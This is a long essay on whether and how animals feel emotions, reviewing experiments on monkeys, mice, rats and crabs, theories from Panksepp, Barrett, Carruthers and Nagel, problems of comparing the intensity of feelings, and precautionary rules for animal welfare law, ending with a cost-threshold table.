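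Even if Panksepp is wrong about where feelings arise, much of his claim about mammals could still hold. Rats also have a cingulate cortex and an insula, which is also involved in human feelings. One experiment found that mice in pain grimaced less after damage to the front of the insula, although the pain still made them contract their abdomens. In people this area contributes to the unpleasantness of pain, so the researchers suggested that the grimace may be a sign of felt pain and the contractions may not. This inference holds only if the insula does the same job in mice as in people. The case for fish and insects depends much more on Panksepp being right about the deep regions.

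### Cues that monkeys do not notice

In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2021), Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues tried to supply the contrast between conscious and unconscious responses that LeDoux finds missing in animals. They looked for a task in which people respond one way when they consciously see a cue and the opposite way when they don't.

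In one experiment, a cue flashed on one side of a screen and a target then appeared on the other side. People who saw the cue learned to look away from it and so found the target faster. When the cue was too brief to notice, it drew people's attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. Rhesus monkeys also found the target faster after a longer cue and more slowly after a very brief one.

This experiment improves on the masking experiments with snakes because conscious and unconscious processing have opposite effects on behaviour, so researchers can tell from the monkey's eye movements which one is operating. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have both unconscious processing and "functional human-like visual awareness".

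A robot could produce the same reversal without seeing anything consciously if it had a camera that swings towards any flash and a slower program that learns where targets appear but needs a longer look at the cue. The experiment shows that monkeys have two processes, and we call one of them conscious because people who use it say that they saw the cue. In Yale Daily News' *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, Ben-Haim and his colleague Steve Chang accept that it is hard to "prove" that an animal without language has conscious experiences. But monkeys are close relatives of ours with similar visual systems, so it is much more reasonable to extend the human interpretation to them than to a robot.

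Carruthers would probably still resist, judging by what he says about an earlier experiment. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could still locate lights on their blind side, but when given a button to signal that there was no light, they pressed it. This looks like human blindsight. Carruthers argues that the monkey is telling us about the light, not about its own lack of awareness, and that a monkey could do this without having conscious experiences at other times. He is right about what the button means. But any doubt that monkeys see consciously even when they respond as sighted people do comes from his theory, not from anything the monkeys did.

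Other experiments test whether monkeys can tell what they know. In one, macaques saw a picture and later either had to take a memory test on it or could choose whether to take one. They did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, as if they could tell when they had forgotten. Carruthers offers a simpler explanation for similar results. An animal torn between two answers becomes anxious, finds the anxiety unpleasant, and opts out if it can. On this account, the animal need not think about its own mind, but its behaviour does depend on an unpleasant emotion, though Carruthers does not think the emotion has to be conscious.

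Ben-Haim's experiment was about vision, and a monkey that consciously sees a snake might not feel afraid of it. Still, if monkeys are conscious of some things, it is more likely that they feel the emotions they have. Judgement bias tests leave that probability unchanged. It is still not certain that monkeys feel their emotions, because people are conscious and have some emotional reactions that they do not feel.

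### Looking for the same contrast in emotion

A comparable experiment on emotion would need a response that people show only when they feel something. In 2025 Isaac Kauvar, Ethan Richman and colleagues at Stanford came fairly close. They puffed air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Both blinked at each puff and then tended to keep their eyes closed longer than the blink required. The patients said the puffs were unpleasant.

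The recordings showed a fast signal that spread across the brain, followed by activity that lasted longer. The researchers then gave the patients ketamine, an anaesthetic, at a dose that left them awake. The patients still blinked, and the fast signal still appeared, but the longer activity faded sooner. They no longer kept their eyes shut and found the puffs less unpleasant. Ketamine changed the behaviour and brain activity of the mice in the same way.

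In the patients, the unpleasant feeling was associated with the lasting response but not with the blink. This gives us more reason to attribute a feeling to a mouse that keeps its eyes shut than to one that only blinks. However, ketamine affects the brain in many ways, and it may have shortened the lasting response and removed the unpleasantness separately. Mice also lack some of the brain areas that LeDoux considers important for human feelings. If those areas turned the patients' lasting activity into a feeling, the same activity in a mouse might not produce one.

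Adam Steiner and David Redish looked for a more specific emotion, regret. They let rats choose whether to wait for food at one place or move on to the next. When a rat had passed up a good offer and then found a worse one, it often looked back, and activity in its orbitofrontal cortex represented the earlier choice. This brain region is also active in people who say they feel regret. Mendl and colleagues call such parallels "particularly compelling". Regret, unlike simple disappointment, requires representing a missed opportunity. The finding is good evidence that rats can do this, though they might do it without feeling sorry.

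Mendl and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that only humans feel their emotions, but they regard measuring conscious feelings in other species as a major challenge. Basile and Brown say in *Declaring Animal Consciousness Does Not Benefit Comparative Cognition* that broad declarations of animal consciousness "grossly overstate our meager evidence". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because we can have good grounds for believing that some animals feel without having a test that would tell us whether a particular rat, or any bee, feels something now.

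### Whether there is anything more to discover

Carruthers later came to think that such a test is impossible because there is nothing for it to find. In *The problem of animal consciousness* (2018), his slides for a talk at New York University, he asks his audience to suppose that scientists know everything about how the mind of a chicken, a salmon or a honeybee works. He thinks that calling the animal conscious would then add no further fact, and that people would only be deciding how to classify it.

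In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (The Brains Blog, 2020), Carruthers argues that nothing in the concept of conscious experience determines whether it applies to a mind that only partly resembles ours. Each of us gets the concept from our own case, where we can also report our experiences and think about them. Some animals have simpler versions of some of these abilities and lack others. On his view, it would be as mistaken to say that animals feel nothing as to say that they have feelings.

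In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, a post on The Brains Blog, Carruthers extends the conclusion to human infants, which would mean there is no fact about whether the babies who had heart surgery without fentanyl felt the operation. Most people will find that hard to believe, and many will take it as a reason to reject the argument. Carruthers could reply that the babies' stress and injuries were real, and that people may care about those whatever they decide to call conscious.

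*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* identifies two other problems with Carruthers's argument. He allows science to overturn our ordinary belief that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, but not our ordinary belief that consciousness has no degrees. He is also too quick to dismiss the possibility that consciousness depends on a core mechanism for broadcasting information around the brain, which many animals may share with us. If there is such a mechanism, scientists who find it in a salmon will have learned that the salmon is conscious. To learn whether it feels afraid, they would still have to find out whether the mechanism broadcasts its fear.

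## Whether real feelings must be like ours

An animal's feelings could be real and still be unlike any of ours. Suppose scientists established that a salmon feels something when a heron's shadow passes over the water. They still wouldn't know whether it feels what a swimmer feels on seeing a shark. The salmon might feel a brief unpleasant jolt with no thought of being eaten, or something for which people have no word.

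The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of which animals besides humans are conscious (the distribution question) from the question of what their experiences are like (the phenomenological question). Premises about what nobody can verify are relevant to the first question at most. Saying that a dog is glad or that an elephant grieves already partly answers the second.

### Nagel's bat

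The best-known discussion of the second question is Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Nagel assumes that bats have experiences. But many bats navigate by echolocation, making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes, and people have no such sense. Nagel can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Imagining this tells him only what it would be like for him to live as a bat does, and he wants to know what it is like for the bat.

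The same mistake is easier to make with a dog, because its life looks more familiar. An owner who imagines being left alone until six thinks of watching the clock and wondering about the traffic, but the dog may be miserable without doing either.

Nagel pointed out that the barrier to knowing what a bat's experience is like also exists between people. Neither he nor someone deaf and blind from birth could know what the other's experience is like, but each can still be confident that the other has experiences. He didn't conclude from the barrier that bats might feel nothing.

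The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the privacy of experience supports scepticism at most about the phenomenological question, which asks what animals' experiences are like. Extending that scepticism to the distribution question, which asks which animals are conscious, would also require assuming that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech. Even the phenomenological question may have partial answers. If pain has characteristic effects, researchers can find out how long an animal's pain lasts and what makes it worse, though they may never find out what echolocation is like.

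### A neighbour's fear

In *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, Kret and colleagues expect each species to have some unique feelings because it has its own body and brain. They expect feelings to be most alike in species that share a long evolutionary history, such as chimpanzees and humans. The title also applies to individuals of one species, whose feelings should vary because they develop differently.

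My neighbour's fear differs from mine, yet I don't doubt that he is afraid when his car skids on ice, so a difference alone shouldn't make me doubt a chimpanzee's fear. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that chimpanzees feel anything, but it doesn't show that I know as much about what a chimpanzee feels as about what my neighbour feels. My neighbour can tell me that everything seemed to slow down, and I can tell him that I just feel sick. By comparing experiences in this way, people have discovered that some of them cannot picture things in the mind's eye. We therefore have a rough idea of how much human experience varies, but no such idea for chimpanzees.

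Kret and colleagues imagine asking an extraterrestrial to pick the two most similar individuals from a human adult, a human infant and an adult chimpanzee. They aren't sure it would pick the two humans. They add that some differences among people, such as those between healthy and brain-damaged people, are larger than those between closely related species, yet we don't deny feelings to any human.

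The example works well against anyone who thinks species membership is what matters. However, overall resemblance is a poor guide, because the resemblance has to be in whatever produces feelings, and researchers don't agree on what that is. The comparison can also make us less confident about infants. We have good reason to believe that a newborn feels pain, but we know very little about how closely its distress resembles an adult's. If a chimpanzee is about as similar to an adult human as a newborn is, we should be just as unsure what the chimpanzee's distress is like.

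### Emotions made with concepts

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review of facial expressions, developed the theory of constructed emotion, which implies that many animals may feel good or bad but probably have no fear, anger or grief. According to the theory, the brain constantly receives signals from inside the body, such as a pounding heart, and from the surroundings, such as the sight of a bear. These signals are ambiguous, since a heart also pounds after a flight of stairs. The brain interprets them by grouping them with similar past occasions under a concept. If it applies the concept of fear, the person gets ready to escape and feels afraid. As Birch (2024) notes in *Emotionless Animals?*, this means that a creature without a concept of fear cannot feel fear.

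The concept is hard to acquire because its instances have so little in common. Birch lists running from a bear, hesitating before walking on to a comedy stage, and freezing at an email about a job application. On Barrett's theory, these belong together because people in a society find it useful to treat them all as responses to a threat. She compares emotions to money. Shells, coins and pieces of paper become money because people agree to trade them for goods, not because of any physical feature.

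Children learn such concepts partly through words. *What is An Emotion?*, by Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, records a debate in which Barrett describes a child whose parents call her fearful at various times when she cries, clings, hides or hits. The child learns to see these as the same thing. Adults differ in how finely they distinguish emotions. Some can say only that they feel bad, while others can tell anxious from weary or jaded. Barrett calls the latter "sommeliers of emotion", and she thinks the skill changes what they feel as well as what they say.

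Barrett accepts that vertebrates, and perhaps some invertebrates, may have affect, the researchers' term for experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. But she thinks an animal could experience emotions as people do only if its brain could form emotion concepts, and that as far as anyone knows, only humans can form concepts this abstract. On her view, the dog trembling in the bath may be having a very unpleasant experience that isn't fear.

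Barrett still allows people to call an animal afraid, but she writes that its fear is "real for human observers, but not necessarily for the creature itself". Birch objects that this has strange results. Suppose a camera films a startled mouse, and years later a scientist watches the film and decides that the mouse was afraid. On Barrett's view, that decision makes it true, from the scientist's perspective, that the mouse was afraid. If nobody had watched the film, it would not have been true. Yet nothing that the mouse felt or did depends on the scientist. People who call animal emotions real mean that they are real for the animal, which Barrett doesn't concede.

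Birch does not think there is compelling evidence for the theory yet. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, know of no study that has tested it on infants. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving the adults names for the categories did not help them learn them. This is some evidence against a special role for words, though adults who already know many emotion concepts may need less help than a child.

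### Inherited emotions

Barrett's main opponents hold that people and other mammals inherited a set of basic emotions, such as the seven systems Panksepp described. Ralph Adolphs, who debated her, also thinks humans and many other mammals have homologous emotion circuits. He identifies an emotion by what causes it and what it makes an animal do, so fear, for example, is the state that makes an animal defend itself against threats.

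Barrett replies that the circuits control actions, and that calling them emotion circuits is the scientist's interpretation. If one scientist thinks a motionless animal is afraid and another thinks it is confused and vigilant, she sees no objective way to decide between them. Adolphs answers that astronomers also infer the existence of stars, but he admits that he doesn't know how to identify the correct function of a state.

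The moderator asked Adolphs and Barrett about a woman who keeps walking fast for several minutes after passing a threatening figure in a dark street, and a fruit fly that does the same after a threat has gone. Adolphs said that both exhibit fear, though the woman's fear involves far more information. Barrett said that using one word for both gives scientists false confidence that studying the fly will explain the woman. Adolphs's view doesn't address conscious experience, so he could be right about the fly even if it felt nothing.

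Some of the evidence for inherited emotions is hard to explain with social concepts. Van Heijst and colleagues cite a study in which human infants reacted to sweet and bitter tastes with nearly the same faces as 11 other primate species. They also mention Panksepp's finding that rats make the same high-pitched calls when people tickle them as when they play. Panksepp adds that animals still play after losing their neocortex, the outer part of the brain, early in life. It is hard to believe that these animals play because they have learned a concept of play. But their behavior does not show what playing feels like to them.

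An inherited expression can accompany different emotions in different species. The silent bared-teeth face of apes is probably homologous with the human smile. Yet Kret and colleagues report that rhesus macaques often made a bared-teeth face at a person in a lab coat holding a catching net, while their noses cooled. Someone who reasoned from shared ancestry alone would have thought the monkeys were pleased.

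Each side can explain much of the other's evidence. Researchers have found that people can translate words such as "anger" and "fear" across more than two thousand languages. Barrett's supporters can say that people everywhere face threats and so arrive at similar concepts. Other emotion words have no simple translation, but defenders of basic emotions can treat the emotions these words name as blends, much as the philosopher Jesse Prinz treats contempt as a blend of anger and disgust.

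van Heijst and colleagues think that the two sides are explaining different things. Theories of basic emotions explain emotions, and Barrett's theory explains feelings. Barrett disagrees, because her theory also covers unconscious changes in the body. If they are right, a dog could inherit much the same fear as its owner and still feel something rather different. The opposing camp promises no more than this. Panksepp, who was sure that all mammals feel their emotions, concluded that people and animals have "similar (albeit not identical)" experiences.

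Birch suggests a compromise based on an analogy with smell. The concept of vanilla picks out a real but complicated pattern in what reaches the nose, which people must learn to recognise. Emotion concepts may pick out real patterns in signals from the body in the same way. Animals could then learn such concepts without social conventions like those that create money. But dogs presumably group smells in ways that are useful to them, and vanilla may not be one of the groups. They may also not group their bodily states into what we call fear and anger.

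Researchers have a practical reason to start by asking only whether an animal feels good or bad. They can test whether it will work to get something or to escape it, but they have no comparable test for whether it has a concept of fear. Even so, saying only that an animal feels good or bad may not be safer than saying it feels fear. Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, suspects that the whole attempt to study animal emotions on Barrett's principles is poorly founded. According to Birch, Viola doubts that feeling good or bad is any less constructed than fear, or any easier to extend to animals.

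### Choosing the word

Researchers have to describe what they see before anyone has settled these disputes. Kret and colleagues cite Andrews's warning that if scientists invent new words for animals and keep the old ones for people, they make it needlessly hard to compare the two. Using the same word also has a drawback, because readers who see "fear" will think of their own fear.

Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, distinguish between descriptive definitions, which record how people ordinarily use a word, and prescriptive ones, which state exactly what a researcher will count. Anderson and Adolphs, for example, count a state as an emotion if it has four features: it is good or bad for the animal, it can vary in strength, it outlasts its cause, and it affects how the animal behaves in other situations. Berridge instead uses inverted commas, writing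 that a rat shows "liking" to indicate that the reaction need not be felt. These devices help specialists understand each other.

Relying on human words can also make us overlook emotions. Japanese has a word, *age-otori*, for looking worse after a haircut, and English speakers recognize the experience once someone explains it. But a dog might have an emotion tied to smell that nobody could explain to us. Mendl and colleagues warn that researchers who start from human emotions risk missing any that only animals have. They also think word choice matters more for some emotions than for others, since states like fear may be widespread, whereas states like envy may occur only in humans and perhaps some other mammals.

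### Describing an elephant beside a body

When the elephant Eleanor died in Samburu, members of her family visited her body. Suppose one of them, a female who had spent most of her time with Eleanor, stands beside the body for an hour. An observer could describe this in several ways, from narrowest to richest.

| Description | What it adds | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She stays near the body | Nothing that a camera would miss | Photographs and GPS positions |
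| She is interested in the body | It is the body that keeps her there | She touches it, and stays longer than at other objects |
| She feels bad | Her state is unpleasant to her | Stress hormones or loss of appetite, if elephants feel their emotions |
| She is distressed at losing Eleanor | The loss of a companion is the cause | Close companions react more than acquaintances do |
| She grieves for Eleanor as dead | She grasps in some way that Eleanor will not get up | She stops trying to rouse her but remains distressed |
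| She grieves as an adult human would | Memories, and thoughts of a future without Eleanor | No accepted test |

Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF system would support the fourth description. According to van Heijst and colleagues, stimulating certain deep brain regions makes animals give separation cries, some drugs ease or intensify their distress, and brain scans suggest that similar pathways are active in people who are sad. If elephants inherited this system along with other mammals, losing a close companion probably distresses them. But a calf that loses sight of its mother in a crowd is also distressed, even though she is still alive, so this evidence isn't enough to support the fifth description. Evidence from our closest relatives is also lacking, since van Heijst and colleagues say that nobody has systematically studied how great apes express sadness or grief with their bodies.

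From the third description on, each description includes the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 0.7 probability that the elephant feels bad, and that if she does, there is a 0.6 probability that losing Eleanor is the cause. The fourth description then has a probability of 0.42. If there is a 0.3 probability that an elephant in this state also grasps that Eleanor is dead, the fifth has a probability of about 0.13. If one in ten such elephants grieves as an adult human would, the last has a probability of about 0.01. Someone who accepts these figures thinks the elephant is probably suffering, but almost certainly not in just the way a widow does.

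The last description sets a higher standard than people apply to each other. A two-year-old whose mother has died may not understand that death is permanent, but few people would say her grief isn't real. An elephant that met only the fourth description could likewise feel real grief without understanding that death is permanent.

### How intense a feeling is

Even if an elephant and a widow both grieve, one may suffer much more than the other. The philosopher Heather Browning, in *Welfare Comparisons Within and Across Species* (2023), explains why this is hard to find out. When two individuals score differently on some measure, such as a stress hormone, we can't tell from the scores alone whether they feel differently or whether their bodies respond to the same feeling with different amounts of the hormone.

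A simple formula makes the difficulty clearer. Let *f* be the intensity of a feeling, *r* the hormone reading, and *k* the amount of hormone that the body releases for each unit of feeling, so that *r* = *kf*. For two individuals A and B,

*f*(B) / *f*(A) = [*r*(B) / *r*(A)] × [*k*(A) / *k*(B)]

Suppose A and B are both people, and A's reading is 20 while B's is 30. Because people's bodies work in much the same way, we might assume that *k*(A) / *k*(B) lies between 0.8 and 1.25. B's feeling is then between 1.2 and 1.9 times as intense as A's, so B feels worse. Now suppose B is a dog, and for all we know the same ratio could be anything from 0.2 to 5. B's feeling could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.5 times as intense as A's, so we can't say which of them feels worse.

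Comparing people's feelings therefore means assuming that the people are similar, which nobody can check directly. Two patients who both rate their pain as seven out of ten may not be in equal pain. But they have the same kind of nerves and brain, and they learned to talk about pain from the same sorts of bumps and burns. Browning argues that this assumption is better justified in some cases than in others. It is presumably safer for two hens of the same breed than for a hen and a farmer. It can be doubtful even between humans, as with the newborns whose stress responses to surgery were several times as large as adults'.

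Instead of measuring hormones, researchers can measure how hard an animal will work. Paul and Mendl treat this effort as a marker of both how intense the animal's state is and whether it is good or bad. If a rat presses a lever 40 times for sugar but gives up after ten presses for plain food, it presumably wants the sugar more. This compares two states of one rat. To compare the rat with a hen that pecks a key 100 times, we would need to know how unpleasant each animal finds the work.

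Choices also can't show how intense an animal's feelings are compared with ours, though they could show how its feelings compare with one another. In the judgement bias test, a rat's best choice at a given chance of food depends only on how much it values the food compared with how much it minds the noise. If all its feelings were half as intense, it would value the food half as much and mind the noise half as much, so it would make the same choices.

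Birch calls the intensity of animals' experiences "an area of massive unknowns". Some animals may feel pain far more intensely than we ever do, while others may feel a serious injury as a mild irritation, as a heavily sedated person might. He separates intensity from how finely an animal sorts its feelings, how small a change it notices, and how many feelings it can have at once. An animal can rank high on one of these and low on another. A falcon sees finer detail than a person does, though the person may sort what she sees into more categories. So if Barrett is right that animals lack concepts such as grief and anxiety, it doesn't follow that they suffer less. Lacking concepts might even make some suffering worse, since a dog in pain at the vet's can't tell itself that it will be home in an hour.

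### Perhaps no fact of the matter

Questions about whether a snail feels anything, and what it feels, seem to have answers even if we can't find them. Carruthers denies this for many animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Papineau and Geoffrey Lee among others with similar views.

A milder version is that consciousness, like baldness, has borderline cases. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting his hairs won't settle it. Some animals' states might likewise fall between conscious and not conscious. Many people find this hard to accept, because even the faintest experience seems to be an experience. Philosophers who believe in borderline cases admit that the idea is counterintuitive, but they think it would be odder if consciousness had appeared all at once.

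Carruthers's argument covers far more animals. He argues that nothing in the concept of conscious experience settles whether it applies to a mind only partly like ours. A healthy adult human has every kind of brain state that the concept might refer to, but a salmon may have only some of them.

If this is right, it was a mistake to assume that every animal either feels fear or does not. If "fear" means a feeling, the claim that a salmon's fear is as real as a swimmer's would be neither true nor false, and the same would go for the claim that the salmon's fear isn't real. A probability of 0.05 that an oyster feels fear could not be an estimate of a hidden fact about the oyster, and a better brain scan would not improve it. Animals and people would not be on a par, because there would still be a definite answer about whether the swimmer feels fear. But the salmon's emotion, as distinct from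 any feeling, would be as real as the swimmer's.

Strong illusionists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that even people are conscious in Nagel's sense. On their view, people misrepresent some of their own mental states as having a special inner quality. Animal feelings would then be as real as human ones, because neither would have that quality. Leonard Dung points out that scientists could still ask which animals have the kinds of states that people misrepresent in this way, and they would probably look for them with much the same experiments as now.

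## Burden of proof and action under doubt

A cook deciding whether to boil a live lobster has to act before anyone settles what lobsters feel. People often respond to such cases with a practical version of the shared-uncertainty argument. They argue that since nobody can be certain about an animal's feelings, we should presume that it has them.

Presuming that animals have emotions could mean believing it, assuming it for research, or acting as if it were true. Each can be reasonable without the others. A doctor may treat a patient for meningitis while thinking the patient probably has flu, because the treatment can't wait for the test. A physicist may spend a month on a theory he expects to be wrong because it is the easiest to check. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, draws similar distinctions and warns that people easily lose track of them. Someone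 who proposes "all living beings are conscious" only to stimulate research may leave listeners more inclined to believe that bacteria are conscious.

Sebo also thinks that evidence should not always prevail when it conflicts with ethical or practical needs. That is reasonable for the assumptions people act on, but not for what they believe. Believing that lobsters feel pain could do a great deal of good without making it any more likely that they do.

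### Two ways to be wrong

In statistical terms, crediting an animal with a feeling it lacks is a type 1 error, and denying it a feeling it has is a type 2 error. Many scientists have accepted Morgan's canon because it protects against type 1 errors. Sober replies that this is not enough to justify the canon, because a rule that encouraged people to see human feelings in animals would protect equally well against type 2 errors. Anyone could avoid one type of error completely by denying feelings to every animal or by crediting them to every animal, including sponges.

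Suppose 50 out of 100 species have feelings. A strict test correctly identifies 25 of these and wrongly includes one species that doesn't have feelings. A lenient test correctly identifies 45 and wrongly includes 20. The strict test makes 26 mistakes and the lenient one 25, so to choose between them we have to decide whether it is worse to miss a species that has feelings or to include one that doesn't.

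Where the burden of proof should lie depends on how the answer will be used. A biologist who wrongly credits worms with feelings may waste years of research. A government that wrongly assumes fish have no feelings may allow suffering on an enormous scale, since fisheries catch between one and three trillion wild fish a year. Sebo thinks it is often far worse to treat a sentient being as an object than to treat an object as a sentient being, though he grants that the second mistake can divert help from those who need it.

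The philosopher Mike Dacey, whom Sebo discusses, thinks we should have no default. If the evidence gives us no reason to prefer one explanation of an animal's behaviour to another, he says, we should endorse neither. This is good advice about belief, but the cook still has to decide whether to boil the lobster alive.

### Reversing the starting assumption

In *Animal Emotions*, Andrews blames some flawed research on scientists' habit of assuming that animals feel nothing. She wants them to "flip the null" hypothesis and presume that animals have emotions until the data give them reason to reject that assumption. She has since extended the proposal to consciousness in all animals.

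One of Andrews's reasons is that the existing assumption has not worked very well. In *What is it like to be a crab?*, she recalls that Francis Crick and Christof Koch helped launch the modern science of consciousness in 1990 by assuming that "higher mammals" have some of its essential features. They thought it was too early to argue profitably about octopuses, flies or worms. Koch later bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, and he lost the bet in 2023.

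Andrews suspects that researchers have been studying animals that are too complicated. She compares them to people who try to learn how machines add by taking apart an electric calculator when they could have started with an abacus. Her simpler animal is the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. It gets used to being tapped, and it learns to avoid salt that it has encountered with garlic.

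The comparison has a weakness, because we know that an abacus adds but don't know that a worm is conscious. If it isn't, biologists could understand every one of its neurons and learn nothing about consciousness, and they might never notice. As Andrews can reply, Crick and Koch also had to assume that their monkeys were conscious, but they had much better evidence for that assumption.

Andrews gives another reason in a conference abstract, *All Animals are Conscious* (2022). She argues that the usual test for consciousness, looking for observable signs of it, almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal, even a sponge. She concludes that we can't find out which animals are conscious until we have a robust theory, and that to get one we should assume they all are and study how their experiences differ. But if a sign appears even in sponges, we could equally conclude that it is a poor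 sign.

Another worry is that researchers who begin by assuming consciousness will never discover its absence. Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, says that further study might show that some species are not conscious, and she hopes scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour in the animals they study. This answers the worry only if researchers say in advance what would change their minds. For example, if Ben-Haim's team had found that monkeys responded to brief and longer cues in the same way, that would have counted against visual awareness in monkeys.

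Sebo agrees with Andrews that the reversed assumption is often productive. For deciding what to believe, he prefers probabilities, and suggests starting at perhaps 25, 50 or 75 per cent for beings that seem relevantly similar to clear cases. The starting point matters a great deal when evidence is weak. Suppose one person starts at 10 per cent and another at 75, and both see evidence that multiplies the odds of consciousness by 6. They end up at 40 and 95 per cent. If the evidence multiplied the odds by 600, they would both end up above 98 per cent.

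### Markers, present and missing

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) set out a more cautious approach, which they call the marker method, in their *Science* essay *Evaluating animal consciousness*. According to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*, researchers first choose one dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object. They then identify behaviour and anatomy that go with it in humans, and check whether the species they are studying has these markers.

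A marker is evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on context. Speech is a marker of certain conscious thoughts and emotions in people, but the essay points out that language models simulate conversation, so speech alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in something that isn't human. It also calls for researchers to study joy as well as pain, and to use non-invasive methods.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers disagree about which markers to use because they hold different theories of consciousness. Those who think consciousness consists in sharing information widely across the brain look for attention and working memory. Supporters of integrated information theory, who think it depends on how a system is physically organised, doubt that anything an animal can do is a good marker. An octopus might therefore do well on one list of markers and badly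 on another.

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when markers are missing. *Can a marker approach exclude?* compares the problem to studying bottle openers. Someone who had examined only corkscrews might conclude that an opener needs a screw, even though some openers work by pumping air under the cork. Similarly, an animal might be conscious by some means that humans don't use. On what Branding, the paper's author, calls the asymmetry view, markers can show that an animal is conscious, but their absence isn't evidence either way. On the symmetry view, an animal that lacks enough of them probably isn't conscious. Branding traces the dispute partly to how people choose markers. For example, those who look for signs that consciousness is performing a particular function can also observe that the function isn't being performed.

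Bayes' rule suggests a compromise. If finding a marker is evidence of consciousness, failing to find it is evidence against consciousness, though possibly very weak evidence. Suppose a marker occurs in 20 per cent of conscious species and 1 per cent of others. Finding it would raise the probability that a species is conscious from 0.5 to 0.95, while failing to find it would lower the probability only to about 0.45. If the marker occurred in 95 per cent of conscious species and 5 per cent of others, its absence would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.05. But nobody knows these percentages for animals very unlike us.

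The three people who wrote the essay also organised the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024, which more than 500 scientists and philosophers have signed. It says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objects that it exaggerates the support even for mammals and birds. Someone who agreed with Lau could still accept a realistic possibility of consciousness, which may be enough for many decisions.

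### Birch's precautionary rule

Governments have long had a precautionary principle for acting on realistic possibilities. In 1992 the United Nations declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious environmental damage. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, adapts the principle to animals with one rule about evidence and another about action.

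Under the evidence rule, lawmakers should treat a whole order of animals (the biological group above the family) as sentient once an experiment that meets normal scientific standards finds at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Under the action rule, they should bring all animals in that order within animal protection law, though Birch leaves open how the law should protect them.

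Birch uses the example of hermit crabs. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave them electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs traded off the quality of a shell against the strength of the shock. A crab that weighs a shock against something else it wants is doing more than pulling away by reflex, and Birch thinks pain is the best explanation. On his rule, this evidence is enough to protect all of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod, the order that includes crabs and lobsters, but not krill, which belong to a different order. Birch still requires the experiments to be as rigorous as any others, and relaxes the standard only for what lawmakers may conclude from them.

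Birch rejects presuming every animal sentient until someone proves otherwise. He says it is hard to see how anyone could, so research would make no difference to the law. The law would also have to cover the fruit flies and nematodes that biologists use in vast numbers. Stauffer (2017), in *Cautions about precautions*, likewise calls such a presumption extreme. Birch can reject this presumption for lawmakers without contradicting Andrews, who recommends an assumption for researchers.

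The history of one European law shows both an appeal and a risk of Birch's rule. In 2005 a panel of experts recommended that a new directive on laboratory animals cover decapods, mainly because morphine had altered crabs' defensive responses in experiments. A later study found no evidence that morphine relieved pain in crabs. By then other evidence, such as the hermit crab experiments, had strengthened the case, but a government that relies on a single indicator won't always have other evidence to fall back on if that indicator fails. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, a reply to commentators, Birch (2017) accepts that one indicator may sometimes call for urgent further investigation instead of immediate protection.

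The final directive left decapods out after biomedical researchers objected. Their best argument, in Birch's view, was that protecting crabs might harm fish, which may have richer experiences. Scientists who test whether chemicals are safe for marine life can sometimes use crabs instead of fish, and they have more reason to do so if crabs involve less paperwork. Birch answers that the law could cover crabs and still make it easier to get permission to use them than fish.

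Other researchers have broadly welcomed the approach. Seth and Dienes, who study consciousness, call its combination of a low bar and a rule for action "both sensible and compelling". Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues defend a later version in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025). They observe that lawmakers often protect a whole class, such as all cephalopods, partly to keep legislation simple. Because a class contains many orders, protecting a whole class means relying on a few well-studied species even more than Birch first proposed.

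### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on what it costs as well as on the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an animal feels what is happening to it, *h* the harm that a precaution would prevent if it does, and *c* the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution prevents *ph* of harm, so it is worth taking when *ph* is greater than *c*, or

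*p* > *c* / *h*

One way to compare cost and harm on the same scale is to ask how much it would be worth paying to prevent the harm if we were sure the animal would feel it. Suppose it would then be worth £10 to spare a lobster from being boiled alive, and stunning it first costs 50p. The cook should stun the lobster if the probability that it would feel the boiling is above 0.05. The table compares this case with others, all with invented figures.

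| Precaution | Cost (*c*) | Harm prevented (*h*) | Threshold (*c*/*h*) | Probability of feeling | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief for a dog after surgery | £20 | £2,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Stunning a lobster | £0.50 | £10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Yes |
| A roomier tank for a lobster | £5 | £10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| A quicker death for an oyster | £0.02 | £1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |

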